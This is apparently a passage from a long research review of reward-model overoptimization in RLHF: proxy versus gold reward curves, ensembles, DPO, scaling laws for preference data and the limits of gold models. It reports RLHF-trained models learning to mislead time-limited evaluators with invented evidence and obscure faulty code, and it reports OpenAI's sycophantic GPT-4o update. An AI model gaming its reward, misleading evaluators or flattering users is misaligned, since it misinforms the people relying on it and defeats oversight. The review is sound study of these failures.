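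Suppose a worker starts idle and can divide a day between activities A and B. A full day of A adds 2 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward, while a full day of B adds 1 to the proxy and 2 to the true reward. At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase both activities, with A growing twice as fast, and this also raises the true reward. Once the day is full, the proxy can rise further only if A replaces B, which lowers the true reward.

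| Stage | Time on A | Time on B | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day becomes full | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy maximized | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The true reward peaks once the available time is used up, then falls as A replaces B. If the true reward had given 3 for A and 2 for B, it would have kept rising, because each replacement would have increased it. Whether the time limit causes a decline therefore depends on what the proxy gets wrong.

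Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop. They treat each reward function as a vector and measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward. An angle of zero means that the two rank all policies identically. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, the rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin(θ) × length of the proxy vector

In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the proxy vector has a length of 2.24, so the cutoff is about 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of movement until the day is full, then only 0.71 while A replaces B. Since 0.71 is below the cutoff, the rule stops the optimization when the day is full, which is where the true reward peaks.

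Because the rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the permitted angle, it can stop too early. For example, a true reward that gives 3 for A and 2 for B is also within 37 degrees of the proxy. The rule would still stop when the day was full, at a true reward of 2.67, although continuing would have raised it to 3.

In the simulations, the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The losses were uneven. In the randomly generated environments, the average loss was 10%, but the median was only about 0.1%. The guarantee also depends on a correct limit for the angle, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too small, the true reward may fall as much as it would have without the rule.

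### Whether a decline is inevitable

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. When the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, the true reward rises indefinitely if the error is normally distributed and can plateau if it is exponentially distributed. In most of the simulated environments, the true reward did not drop even when the agent fully maximized the proxy.

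A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues comes closest to proving that optimizing a flawed proxy inevitably lowers the true reward. As Karwowski and colleagues summarize it, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be "unhackable", whatever the environment and true reward. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. But optimization won't necessarily make that change just because it exists. In the time example, replacing an hour of B with an hour of A is always possible, but optimization doesn't do so until the day is full.

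These counterexamples should give developers little reassurance, because nobody has verified that their conditions hold for a real reward model. Light-tailed error is not enough if the error varies with quality, and Kwa and colleagues' example shows that even a partial improvement in accuracy can create a peak. They also warn that their PPO result does not make failure "inevitable" whenever error is heavy-tailed, since that result depends on training settings.

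A decline in true reward also does not show that extremal Goodhart caused it. Thomas and Kwa classify independent heavy-tailed error as regressional, but such error can make true reward rise and then fall. Part of β, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart, could therefore be regressional if their proxies had such errors.

The time example is harder to classify. If all possible ways of dividing the day are equally likely, including those with idle time, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.5. Among days with no idle time, the correlation is −1. One could call this extremal Goodhart because the relationship changes at the edge of what is possible, and a test of whether the proxy ranks heavily optimized policies less accurately would support that label. But the proxy's weights are equally wrong for an idle worker and a busy one. Training it on unusual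 schedules would help only if that corrected its weights for A and B, and the developer could have learned the correct weights just as well from ordinary schedules.

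## Later experiments: ensembles, direct preference training and more preference data

If a fall in gold reward depends on the kind of errors a proxy makes, changing the proxy should change the curve. Since 2023, researchers have combined several reward models into one score, trained directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy.

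### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The team then combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimization takes their average, and worst-case optimization takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization starts from the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

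combined score = mean − λ · variance

An invented example with λ = 0.5 shows how the three differ.

| Response | Scores from the five proxies | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one proxy | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Good answer | 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fools all five | 7 from all five | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Averaging ranks the response that only one proxy overrates above the good answer, but the two conservative methods don't. All three methods give the top rank to the response that every proxy overrates.

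Coste and colleagues saw no decline in gold reward with either conservative method under best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. Averaging also prevented a decline when the labels were clean, but not when 25% of them were wrong. At the largest n, the ensembles beat the average single proxy in gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The noisy case is the better test because single proxies with clean labels showed little decline in that range.

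Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative methods reduced the decline in gold reward but didn't remove it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the decline without the loss of gold reward seen with a single proxy, which needed a penalty twenty times as strong. In one experiment of 10,000 PPO steps, more than three times the usual length, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best value.

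In the single-proxy runs, gold reward under best-of-n declined for some of the five proxies and not for others, even though all five had the same size, data and settings and differed only slightly in their error on held-out comparisons. The proxy with the highest held-out error was among those that showed no decline. Whether a curve falls can therefore depend on the random seed, so a formula based only on proxy size and data could not predict it.

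### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained the proxies on human preference labels for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarizing news articles accurately, they trained the proxies to judge whether a text supports a statement.

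They also varied the pretraining of the models in an ensemble. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. A "finetune ensemble" combines five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version, as in the earlier study. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five models that each come from a different pretrained version.

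The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models ranked 71.4% of held-out pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences were clearer under optimization. When two models from different pretrained versions each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretrained version with the selecting model also scored its choices higher than the other models did, probably because they had inherited some of the same errors.

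Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger T5 reward model on the same preference data to score the optimized policies. They ran best-of-n sampling only up to n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for the assistant, which correspond to KL divergences of about 3.2 and 2.5 nats from the starting policy. Ensembles helped in that range. With the largest proxies, the selected Reddit summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single proxy chose them, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble (all with averaged scores).

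Reinforcement learning reached much higher KL, and in some runs the larger model's score fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single proxies, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and only for the smallest proxies with pretrain ensembles. The team also evaluated the policies with a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data. Under PaLM 2, the policies' win rate fell with increasing KL more often than under the first judge.

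These declines show that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. They don't directly contradict the earlier study, since the two teams used different labels, judges and training procedures. Each point on the Google team's curves is a policy trained roughly to convergence at one penalty strength, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked gold reward and KL during a run. A policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest proxy score possible at that KL distance.

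Eisenstein and colleagues also found five behaviours that the policies had learned and that no ensemble prevented. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses contained lists. After training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries, trained for accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids the risk of stating them incorrectly.

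An ensemble can penalize a response only if its members disagree about it. Their disagreement is a good guide near the decision boundary, where the training data leaves the better answer in doubt. Far from that data, the members can all extrapolate the same way and agree on a wrong score. Policy optimization tends to move responses into just that region. Pretraining with different seeds makes the members more varied, but they still have the same design and learn from the same comparisons. (The five habits show how far the policies had moved, not how much worse they had become. For that, the evidence is the two judges' scores.)

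*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. A single network with three scoring layers reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate networks, and it needs less compute. By the reasoning above, three layers on one network should share most of their errors, so we can learn little from this result about habits like the lists.

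### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the usual objective, which is to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength τ, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_init(response) · exp(reward / τ)

Solving for the reward gives

reward = τ · log [ π(response) / π_init(response) ] + constant

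where the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt and so doesn't affect predicted preferences. Developers can therefore treat the log ratio as an "implicit reward" and train the policy itself on the comparisons, raising the ratio for preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same implicit reward with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty strengths for each combination of method and model size. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries for 256 posts, and they used the policy's win rate in place of the gold reward.

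For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as policies moved further from their starting point. The 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse almost immediately. Runs with weak penalties often peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then declined. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A win rate near 50% measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about three points, so a small dip in one run could be noise. The same rise and fall across methods and sizes is harder to attribute to noise, and the team saw similar trends with another model on Anthropic's data.

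The team fitted the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues, R = d(α − β log d), to these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the kind of curve that the 2022 paper used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The win rates rise and then fall, but these fits don't establish which of the two formulas in d describes them better.

It is less clear that "reward-model overoptimization" describes the hump. The implicit reward serves as the proxy, but nobody plots it separately beside the win rate. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the implicit reward equals τ times the KL divergence, leaving out the constant. At a fixed penalty strength, the proxy score therefore rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference policy, whatever the quality of its responses. This rise is true by definition, rather than a measured result as it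 was in Gao's experiment.

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these methods. The usual explanation for it also doesn't apply directly, because DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new responses during training. They suggest instead that the comparisons leave the policy underdetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which no labeller has seen.

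Judged quality does decline here, and training on imperfect data causes the decline. "Overfitting" or "overtraining" would describe it at least as well as reward-model terminology. Response length alone doesn't explain the decline, which remained and may have become worse when the team corrected for DPO's tendency to produce long responses.

*RePO* (2025) departs further from the 2022 design, dropping its separate reward model, gold model and KL divergence. It plots GPT-4 win rates, again used in place of the gold reward, against the average margin by which the implicit reward of preferred responses exceeds that of rejected ones.

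### Fresh comparisons from an AI judge

DPO can also use new comparisons throughout training. In this online version, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a judge picks one, and the policy is trained on that choice. The judge is a proxy in the original sense because it evaluates responses the policy has just produced.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this method for creative writing. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label comparisons, then trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately.

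In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the earlier policy's stories would beat the later policy's in about 85% of the gold evaluator's comparisons.

Training had raised that judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed story pairs from 60.0% to 83.2% before it was used to train the policy. Yet at step 460, a policy trained against the untrained version of the same judge had a gold rating of 542, slightly higher than that of the policy trained against the trained judge. The trained judge's policy reached the higher peak rating, so which judge leads to the better policy depends on when policy training stops.

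Reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak. The two types were also trained differently, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. Raychev and colleagues caution that their gold evaluator's agreement with votes on human-written stories doesn't establish that it is reliable on stories written by an optimized policy.

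### How far more comparisons can raise the peak

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes the law for preference data that Gao and colleagues had been unable to find. Under this law, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

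The law comes from a simple model of selection. Picture a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The initial policy chooses among the relevant responses without knowing their rewards, and the M comparisons are the only source of information about which are better. For any policy that uses this information,

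gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Two limits produce this bound. The first applies even to a policy with access to every reward. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and concentrating on one response in n requires a KL divergence of about log n nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise the reward by at most σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. If a response appears in no comparison, the best estimate of its quality is the average. At best, therefore, the data can be used to find the best of about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

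Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.001 (an illustrative value).

| Comparisons (M) | Largest possible gain from the data | KL at which the two limits meet (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.97 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 2.87 | 4.1 |
| 300,000 | 3.58 | 6.4 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 |

Each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before. The last column gives a suggested limit on optimization, because moving the policy beyond that distance can't raise the upper bound.

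The paper also proves that some choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound. The construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, so 300,000 comparisons would fully rank 774 responses. The same rate holds with noisy labels, though the constant gets worse.

The upper bound flattens but doesn't predict a decline. The proxy used in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward. Allowing more KL therefore can't lower the gold reward. The authors warn that going beyond the recommended distance risks overoptimization, but that risk comes from flaws in real proxies, which the theory leaves out.

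A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy. The team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Best-of-n then chose among up to 8,192 responses (a KL divergence of about 8 nats) for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the team recorded the highest average gold reward across all the values of n it tried.

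With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence against fast growth.

The evidence for the square root is much weaker. A curve in log M, without the root, explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root curve. With noisy labels, about a third of them changed, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With clean labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies significantly better.

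√(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart over this range because they have almost the same shape. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in log M that matches √(log M) at both ends stays within about 4% of the total rise. The choice matters more for extrapolation, since a further hundredfold increase in data would add 59% of the earlier rise under √(log M) and 74% under log M.

Each prompt in this experiment contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. A proxy trained on only two prompts probably suffers from too little variety as well as too little data. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer collected more comparisons on the same prompts.

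The "peak" is the highest point on a grid that ends at n = 8,192, so if a curve was still rising there, its last point would count as its peak. Better proxies tend to peak later, so this would most likely understate the results for the largest datasets and make growth with dataset size look slower. The paper charts gold reward against n for four dataset sizes, but its text doesn't give the n at which each peak occurred or the size of any later fall.

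The fitted law therefore supports diminishing gains from more data, and would hold equally well if no curve turned down. Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second method that imitates reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. This method can't exceed a KL divergence of about 9 nats, and it doesn't train a policy. They list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

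### Runs in which gold reward keeps rising

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 contain curves without a decline, usually for a new method being compared with older ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) presents a method that discourages a policy from producing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. With this method, gold and proxy rewards both rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes, while most of the older methods still overoptimized. The paper suggests that the method may have worked because the policy wrote fewer unfamiliar responses and so met fewer of the proxy's extrapolation errors. This is what one would expect if extremal Goodhart had caused the declines.

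*APLOT* (2025) changes how the proxy learns from comparisons. With a 27-billion-parameter gold model and 300 prompts unlike the training data, its gold reward rose steadily over the whole best-of-n range. Several older reward models levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats, which is only about the best of 19 responses. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, saw hardly any decline at 8.4 nats with clean labels. The number of nats at which gold reward stops rising evidently varies between setups.

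Under PPO, the older methods in *GRAM-R²* (2025) show the classic pattern: the gold score falls early in training while the proxy score climbs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) provides weaker evidence, from a best-of-n test that went up to n = 405, or 5 nats. Of three proxies, the standard one gave its selected responses the highest normalized scores, but the gold model scored those responses lowest. This reversal is evidence of a gap between proxy and gold scores, but not of a decline in the gold score.

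A rising curve shows only that gold reward did not fall within the range tested. Researchers who propose a method also have a reason to look harder for declines in competing methods. Wolf and colleagues compared many ways of retraining proxies without promoting one of their own, and found that a small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method.

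## What a gold reward model can and cannot show

In most experiments since 2022, a model supplied the gold reward. People might have scored the same responses differently. But using a model as the judge has advantages over human raters, and some questions can hardly be studied any other way.

### What the setup makes possible

The most obvious advantage of a gold model is the volume of labels it can supply. Gao and colleagues needed labels for 100,000 comparisons, and then gold scores for up to 60,000 responses to a single prompt. A gold model needs only computing time to produce these, whereas human raters could have to make over 21,000 judgements for a single ten-point curve.

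Researchers also know exactly how the labels arise. A proxy that disagrees with the gold model is wrong by definition, whereas a proxy that disagrees with a human labeller may be wrong, the labeller may have been careless, or the two may reflect different standards. The gold model also gives the same response the same score every time, so researchers can change the proxy's size or training data and know that the labelling has stayed the same.

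A gold reward model allows measurements that would be impractical with people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) checks every 50 training steps how often the proxy and the gold model agree on which of two fresh responses from the current policy is better. A test for extremal Goodhart needs that kind of data, which human raters could provide only by labeling new pairs at every check. Researchers could also train a policy directly on the gold reward. If its gold score still fell, the training algorithm would be at fault, not the proxy.

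A gold score for every response also lets researchers look beyond the average. Wolf and colleagues point out that average scores can hide disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. For example, if 90% of a policy's responses improve by a third of a point and the other 10% get worse by three points, the average doesn't change.

Finally, this setup can reveal when a prediction is wrong. Gold scores contain so little noise that even a small error in Gao and colleagues' forecast for n = 60,000 would probably have been visible. A few hundred human ratings per point might not have revealed it.

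### Errors in the gold model

The gold model is itself a reward model, so it too has to extrapolate to the unusual text that heavy optimization produces. If it overrates strange text, the gold reward stays too high and the decline appears too late or not at all. If it underrates good responses because they are unfamiliar, the curve shows a decline that people would not see. Human raters also saw a decline in the 2020 summarization experiment, so such declines are not always caused by using a model as the judge. But that experiment doesn't show whether human ratings would peak at the same point as the gold reward in later experiments.

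High accuracy on ordinary responses would not be enough to show that a gold model is reliable on optimized ones. Wen and colleagues found that a proxy's accuracy only partly predicts overoptimization, and there is no reason to trust accuracy more for a gold model.

As with Anthropic's two reward models, errors that the gold model and the proxy share stay hidden. The proxy learns some of them from the gold model's labels, and similar designs and pretraining can produce others. In the 2022 experiment, every reward model used the GPT-3 architecture. Raychev and colleagues took their gold evaluator and their smaller judges from one model family, Qwen3. Shared errors make the gold curve too high, and its decline too late and too shallow. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real settings because of "substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models).

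Taking the gold model from another family would make the two models less similar in design, but the proxy would still learn the gold model's mistakes from its labels. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model grades responses against a list of criteria during training, and a panel of three models from different companies, rather than a single judge, then grades the same responses. The panel's verdict on each criterion is the one that all three support. On medical and science questions, each member matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another in comparable tests. The paper nevertheless calls the panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth". Both sets of grades use the same criteria, so comparing them won't reveal a criterion that rewards the wrong thing.

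The curves may also be biased if the gold model is too easy to imitate. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also assumes that available reward models generally cannot represent the true human reward. In the 2022 experiment, however, the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model and had the same architecture. If human judgement is much harder to imitate than the gold model, a proxy of the same size trained on human labels would start to fail sooner than the curves suggest.

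### Clean labels and a single judge

A proxy should learn more from Gao and colleagues' 90,000 noise-free labels than from 90,000 human ones, so the curves probably overstate how well a given amount of data protects against overoptimization in practice. Coste and colleagues' runs with deliberately wrong labels also suggest this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* lists the greater consistency of model-based judgements as a difference between the synthetic setup and the real world, and tries to compensate by having a language model imitate a human labeller.

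Adding wrong labels at random may overcorrect, though, because human errors should be concentrated in close comparisons. Under the usual reward-model formula, a labeller picks the worse of two responses about 27% of the time when their rewards differ by one point, and about 5% of the time when they differ by three. Random errors affect obvious cases just as often as close ones, and a wrong label on an obvious case probably distorts the proxy more. Human labellers also have consistent biases, which collecting more labels will not average out.

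All the results also depend on which gold model the researchers chose. This makes the exact numbers less certain, though it doesn't shift the curve in a predictable direction. The rise and fall has appeared with other gold models, but the position of the peak could well depend on the choice, and even the frequency of a decline differed between the two judges that Eisenstein and colleagues used. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a different learned judge and got an inconclusive result. A finding such as "gold reward peaks at 20 nats" therefore applies to a particular combination of policy, proxy and gold model, and doesn't give developers a general stopping point.

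### Three gaps between a proxy and what people want

Gao and colleagues consider a different limitation to be the main one. Their experiment measures overoptimization caused by the mismatch between the reward model and the labels it was trained on, but not overoptimization caused by the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. Their example of the second kind is a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people giving feedback approved, so even a perfect model of their approval would have rewarded this behavior.

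leogao's forum post about the paper says that this missing mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what its designers want. In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested that reward-model training involves two levels of proxy. A reply counted three, which it called the train–test gap, the data–RM gap and the intent–data gap. The examples in this table are invented.

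| Gap | Example | In the gold-model setup |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test: the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses | The proxy has never seen a 3,000-word answer and overrates it | Lowers the gold curve |
| Data–RM: the reward model does not capture its training data perfectly | The proxy misses factual errors that the labels penalize, even in ordinary answers | Lowers the gold curve |
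| Intent–data: the labels do not reflect what people want | Labellers prefer an answer with a convincing but invented source | Absent, because the labels define the truth |

The gold curve combines the train–test and data–RM gaps, and we can't tell from its shape alone how much each contributes. It doesn't measure the intent–data gap. This limits what we can conclude from the finding that larger proxies overoptimize less. As proxies improve, the gold curve should approach the one that training on the gold reward would produce. But a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would also reproduce every mistake in the gold model's labels.

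The commenter suggested a simpler proxy as a general remedy, by analogy with overfitting. The respondent agreed that this probably helps a lot, but said it fails if the data are flawed or the simplest rule that fits them is bad. For example, "prefer answers that look well sourced" may fit the labels better and be easier to learn than "prefer answers that are well sourced".

A simple example shows which way the omission biases the curve. Suppose the gold reward equals what people want plus a labelling error, and the proxy score equals the gold reward plus a further error. If all three components are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, responses with a proxy score 3 points above average will, on average, be 2 points above average in gold reward but only 1 point above average in what people want. The gold curve would show a loss of one third of the apparent gain, when the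 real loss is two thirds. The gold reward overstates the improvement because selecting for a higher gold reward also selects for labelling errors that raise it. Responses still move closer to what people want in this example, but they could move further from it while the gold reward kept rising if labelling errors were heavy-tailed or larger for bad responses.

### Human approval without greater correctness

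The intent–data gap can be measured directly when a task has answers that researchers can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared three things that most experiments merge: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the reward used in training. (Jiaxin Wen, the first author, is not the Wen who led the work on reward-model accuracy.)

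One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already established the correct answer. The other task was to write short programs. A program was correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, and problems had 34 tests on average. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

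The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after the training. These judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which version of the model had produced each output. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

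| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. A gold model that imitated the evaluators well would have shown an improvement.

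The evaluators hadn't become careless after the training. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the case, made more errors after the training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Their comments and the outputs suggest how the trained models misled them. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training.

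When the team trained on correctness itself, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues describe the result as a consequence of Goodhart's law, because human approval became a less accurate measure once training targeted it. The result fits the Hoskin and Strathern wording better than a falling gold curve does, because the researchers could check the measure against correct answers. But correctness did not fall, so the result shows only a gap between approval and correctness. The team also compared the models only before and after training, so we don't know whether more training would have made the answers worse. The models are small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better.

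### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A failure of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

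The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive user results.

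Lambert presents the episode as an example of overoptimization. It is good evidence that user approval can differ from what a developer wants, and that several checks can miss the difference. It is weaker evidence for the curves, because OpenAI published no proxy scores, KL values or series of measurements taken during training. OpenAI had also changed the proxy, not just trained harder against the old one. Even light training on the new mix of rewards might have made the model more sycophantic. In that case, stopping earlier would not have solved the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have contributed.

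A gold model trained on the same thumbs-up data would probably have scored the update highly. The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such qualitative concerns even when its user tests look good.

### Checking gold scores against people

The obvious way to validate a gold model is to ask people whether they agree with its scores on responses from heavily optimized policies. Such checks seem very rare. Behavior-Supported Regularization, for example, used the synthetic setup because human analysis was too expensive.

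*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) contains one of the closest attempts. Two of its authors each judged 200 comparisons between a policy's responses and reference responses, drawn from checkpoints throughout a PPO run. They agreed with each other 78% of the time and with the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, about 75% of the time. Two judges who each favoured the policy in a random 70% of cases would agree 58% of the time, so the agreement is moderate but better than chance.

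The check doesn't show whether agreement gets worse as optimization continues, because it combines all the checkpoints. If there were ten, each would have only about 20 examples and a standard error of nearly ten points. The judge was also a general language model, not a gold reward model that had labelled the proxy's training data. The policy was trained with a method designed to prevent reward hacking, so it may have produced few of the responses on which people and the judge would disagree most.

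Human checks can provide even less evidence. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies reward hacking in image generation, reports human preferences on 30 prompts, each judged once by one of the paper's authors. A check this small could reveal a very obvious failure, but not locate the peak of an overoptimization curve.

A better experiment would use the standard setup and save the policy at about ten distances from its starting point, including several well past the gold reward's peak. People who had not labelled any of the training data would judge the responses quickly, as ordinary labellers do, and experts with ample time and access to sources would judge the same responses carefully. If all three curves peaked at about the same distance, the gold model would be a good guide to when to stop. If both groups' scores peaked earlier than the gold reward, the gold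 model would be extrapolating badly. If the quick judges' scores kept rising with the gold reward while the experts' fell, the intent–data gap would be responsible. The experiment should also include a second proxy trained directly on human labels, since the first could look unusually good merely because it imitates another model.

The careful judgements would take the most time. Suppose the ten points again need 21,000 judgements, enough to detect differences of three percentage points between neighbouring policies. At ten minutes each, the limit for the programming task, they would take 3,500 hours, compared with 150 hours for the whole of Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' human study. Yet ten minutes was too short for their evaluators to judge reliably. If three experts each spent half an hour on every response, one curve with one proxy would take 31,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time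 work.

Using tasks with checkable answers would avoid most of this expense, because tests could replace the experts. But such tasks leave out qualities such as tact or good writing, which reward models are often meant to capture. A less ambitious check would also be much cheaper, since detecting a drop in preference from 60% to 50% takes about 200 judgements per policy. With about 600 quick judgements, researchers could compare the starting policy, the policy at the gold peak and one far beyond it. This wouldn't produce a scaling law, but it would show whether human preference falls sharply where the gold score does.

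## How papers, textbooks and summaries restate the result

In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues claim only that because a reward model is an imperfect proxy, optimizing its value too much "can hinder ground truth ...". Later writers have described the experiment as a proof of the law, a guarantee about flawed scoring systems in general, and a measurement of true quality.

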